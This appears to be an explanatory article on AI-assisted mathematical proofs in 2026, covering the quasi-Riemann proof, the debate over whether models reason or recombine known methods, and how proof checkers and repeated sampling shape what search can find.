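### Inside the quasi-Riemann proof

Number theorists have already explained one of the October proofs in some detail. It concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … for *s* greater than 1. Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers. Its zeros, the points where it equals zero, determine how evenly the primes are spread. A zero with real part *b* makes the number of primes up to *x* differ from a smooth estimate by as much as *x*^*b*, ignoring slower-growing factors.

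The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. Before October, mathematicians knew that the real parts were all below 1, but couldn't rule out zeros arbitrarily close to 1. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that some fixed gap separates the real parts from 1. According to *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)* (2026), OpenAI's two papers on it rule out zeros with real parts above 7/8 and 11/12. There are about 10^38 primes up to 10^40. A limit of 7/8 keeps that count within about 10^35 of the standard estimate, and the full hypothesis would keep it within about 10^20.

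The proof uses cubic Gauss sums, which seem to have little to do with the problem. To compute a simple version for the prime 7, we cube the numbers from 0 to 6 and divide each cube by 7, which leaves the remainders 0, 1, 1, 6, 1, 6 and 6. Adding cos(2π*r*/7) for each remainder *r* gives 4.74, and dividing by the largest possible size, 2√7, gives 0.90. Other suitable primes give other values between −1 and 1.

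If these values were random, a million of them would typically add up to about 1,000, the square root of a million. Samuel Patterson included sums for other numbers as well as primes, and found that *N* sums add up to around *N*^(5/6), which is 100,000 for a million (Quanta Magazine, 2022). In 2024, Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł published a proof of Patterson's conjecture about how this bias affects the primes, but they had to assume a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's proof uses some of their techniques to establish part of the Riemann hypothesis itself.

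A follow-up paper, *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026), sets out how the main pieces fit together:

1. Tomio Kubota constructed a highly symmetric function, the cubic theta function, in the 1960s. Patterson worked out its coefficients in 1977, and they involve cubic Gauss sums.
2. The proof forms a weighted average from this function and expresses it in two ways. One expression comes from the function's symmetry, and the other comes from its coefficients and so contains the Gauss sums.
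3. The next stage of the argument uses both expressions together. It also needs estimates of how large such sums can be on average.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof relies on previously hidden connections between old concepts and introduces no new ones. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The route from Gauss sums to the zeros of the zeta function is new.

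Other researchers quickly varied that approach. *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)* replaces the cubic Gauss sums with quartic ones, which use fourth powers. The proof is shorter, but its limit, 599/600, is much weaker. The argument also changes in ways that go beyond this substitution. An additional factor makes one term of the calculation vanish, and a published bound on zeros replaces estimates that the original derived separately. By October 15, the company Axiom Math had also produced a Lean proof of a related result, which *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions over number fields and Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) cites.

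### Recombination or reasoning?

These proofs can be read as combining known methods, which would mean that interpolation can achieve more than its critics thought. Dunn's remark and several other accounts fit this reading. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that on a very early look the Riemann proof seems to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and on the Langlands program, a network of links between distant parts of number theory.

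Tao also describes a proof by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, again with heavy use of AI, that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time without any outside force. The proof constructs an approximate solution numerically, then shows that an exact one lies nearby, which is one of the routes experts expected. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) writes that one of OpenAI's two arguments for the four-dimensional disproof also follows an existing program, which Morrison helped develop as a research mathematician. Lean has checked the other argument.

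The clearest example of AI-assisted work using an old method is the search for elliptic curves of high rank. Elliptic curves are equations of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and a curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate its infinitely many fractional solutions. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. In November, Quanta Magazine presented the race as a sign of AI's current limits.

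The opposing reading is that even if producing a long chain of correct steps to an unknown result counts as blending, it can still be reasoning. Mathematicians impressed by the results have mostly praised them without addressing this question. According to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), Timothy Gowers called the unit-distance disproof "a milestone in AI mathematics", and Daniel Litt called it the first autonomous AI result that was exciting in itself. Buckmaster (2026), in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, compares the moment to the chess computer Deep Blue's match against Garry Kasparov. That comparison is about strength, since Deep Blue won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions and people still disagree about whether it understood chess.

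The argument that models reason has to rest on the proofs themselves. Suppose a proof applies 20 techniques in a particular order, and a specialist knows 1,000 techniques. There are 10^60 possible sequences, and nearly all of them fail. The hard part is finding one that works, and saying that the model recombined known techniques doesn't explain how it did so. Blending the most similar solved problems helps little when the useful technique comes from a distant part of the subject.

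Mathematicians had also long expected that a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would need new concepts. In the first week of October, someone who believed that models could only recombine existing ideas would probably have predicted that a model couldn't prove it. It is fair to describe the proof's ingredients as recombined, but that description came after the proof and didn't predict it. If recombining ideas doesn't count as reasoning, then most human mathematicians don't reason either, since most good papers join existing ideas in a new way.

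The correctness of the finished proofs is weaker evidence of good reasoning than it seems. If every line of the Riemann proof had a one in a million chance of being wrong, its 17 million lines would contain about 17 errors. The proof has no errors partly because Lean rejects faulty steps and lets the model try again. With a strict checker and unlimited time, a poor reasoner would also find a correct proof, but with limited time it would need good ideas about what to try.

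It is also hard to tell how much of the proofs is new. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood noted that the unit-distance proof didn't credit very similar ideas in the literature. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) argues that anyone who proves a theorem should explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already known, and that OpenAI's October manuscripts don't attribute ideas properly. Readers who don't know the literature may therefore think a model came up with ideas that it retrieved from earlier work.

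A model can also produce a correct proof without the compact grasp of a subject that the working sense of understanding requires. Akhil Mathew, who suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, told Fortune that current models give the "how" without the "why". Claude's attempts to write out the Riemann proof for human readers came to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively, which would give some indication of how much of that length was needed.

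### Training data that no person wrote

A proof checker can also serve as the grader in reinforcement learning, so that proofs found by search become training data. The model attempts problems whose solutions may not be in the corpus, learns from the proofs that pass, and moves on to harder problems.

Suppose a model attempts each of a million problems 100 times, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success on each attempt. It will solve about 95,000 of the problems at least once. Those proofs may be new to the world, but like the proofs that AlphaProof generated, they come from computation alone, without any new observations.

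The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes a system by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues that solved nine open Erdős problems. A language model proposes proof strategies, and the proof checker Lean verifies each step. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that a model found ten new results, at a total cost of roughly $2,000 in tokens, and then formalized each argument in Lean.

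A model can keep searching without a formal checker if it has other ways to test its ideas. Anthropic describes how an unreleased version of Claude found a new lower bound connected with the zeta function. A staff member who isn't a mathematician had asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, and its first 650 ideas all failed. After another prompt, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed each other's work. The 650 failures left a record of what doesn't work, which may not have been in any existing text.

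This changes what the threshold claim is about, because the machine produces the answers by searching and checking, whereas human writers worked out the answers in an ordinary corpus. Even if a later model only blended these proofs, that wouldn't explain where they came from. But the method only works for questions whose answers a program can check.

### What repeated attempts can reach

Search succeeds only if the model proposes a good answer often enough. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds is

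1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 1/1,000, the chance of at least one success is about 1 percent with ten attempts and 63 percent with 1,000. If *p* is 10^−12, the chance is only about one in a million, even with a million attempts.

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) made this limit precise for best-of-*N* sampling, in which a model writes *N* answers and a grader picks the best. They compare the model with an expert. If the expert writes a certain proof half the time and the model writes it once in 2,000 attempts, the ratio of their probabilities is 1,000, and the model needs on the order of 1,000 attempts to find the proof. They proved that best-of-*N* falls short of the expert roughly in proportion to how often this ratio exceeds *N*. The method therefore works if and only if the pretrained model gives good answers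 enough probability. They call this property coverage, a use of the term that is unrelated to swapping equivalent parts.

They also point out that there is little hope of meeting this condition unless the training data give good answers some probability. A language model gives every possible string of tokens at least a tiny probability, including proofs that nobody has written, so this requirement does not prove that models can't go beyond their data. Whether a model can find such a proof in practice depends on how small its probability is.

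Testing each step of a proof separately can greatly reduce the number of tries a model needs. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and the model has a 1/10 chance of getting each one right. A complete attempt succeeds with probability 10^−100. If a test could always identify the right step, the model would need about ten tries per step, or 1,000 in all. Lean can't provide such a test, because it checks whether a step is valid, not whether it leads toward the goal. The model has to estimate that itself or use hints such as numerical checks.

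Reinforcement learning may help by making useful steps more likely. If practice on short problems raises the chance of each correct step from 1/10 to 1/2, the chance of completing a ten-step proof rises from one in ten billion to about one in 1,000. The trained model can then find proofs that the original model would almost never have produced, even though it could sometimes produce each step.

For reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues say only that some form of their condition is thought to be necessary. They cite earlier studies in which a model's success with many attempts strongly predicted how well it did after reinforcement learning. In one of these, from 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their pretrained versions when allowed a few attempts, but worse when allowed many. The training had apparently made the models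 more likely to produce solutions they could already find, without adding new ones.

Other experiments from 2025 suggest the opposite. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reported that much longer training on varied tasks let a small model solve some problems that its pretrained version failed in every attempt. A finite number of failures can't show that the pretrained version had no chance of success, but someone who can run only a limited number of attempts is still unlikely to get a solution from it.

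The 2026 proofs don't establish how much reinforcement learning contributed. To find out, researchers would have to test the model from before reinforcement learning on the same open problems, with the same checker and number of attempts. OpenAI hasn't released the model that produced the October manuscripts, so only OpenAI can make that comparison.
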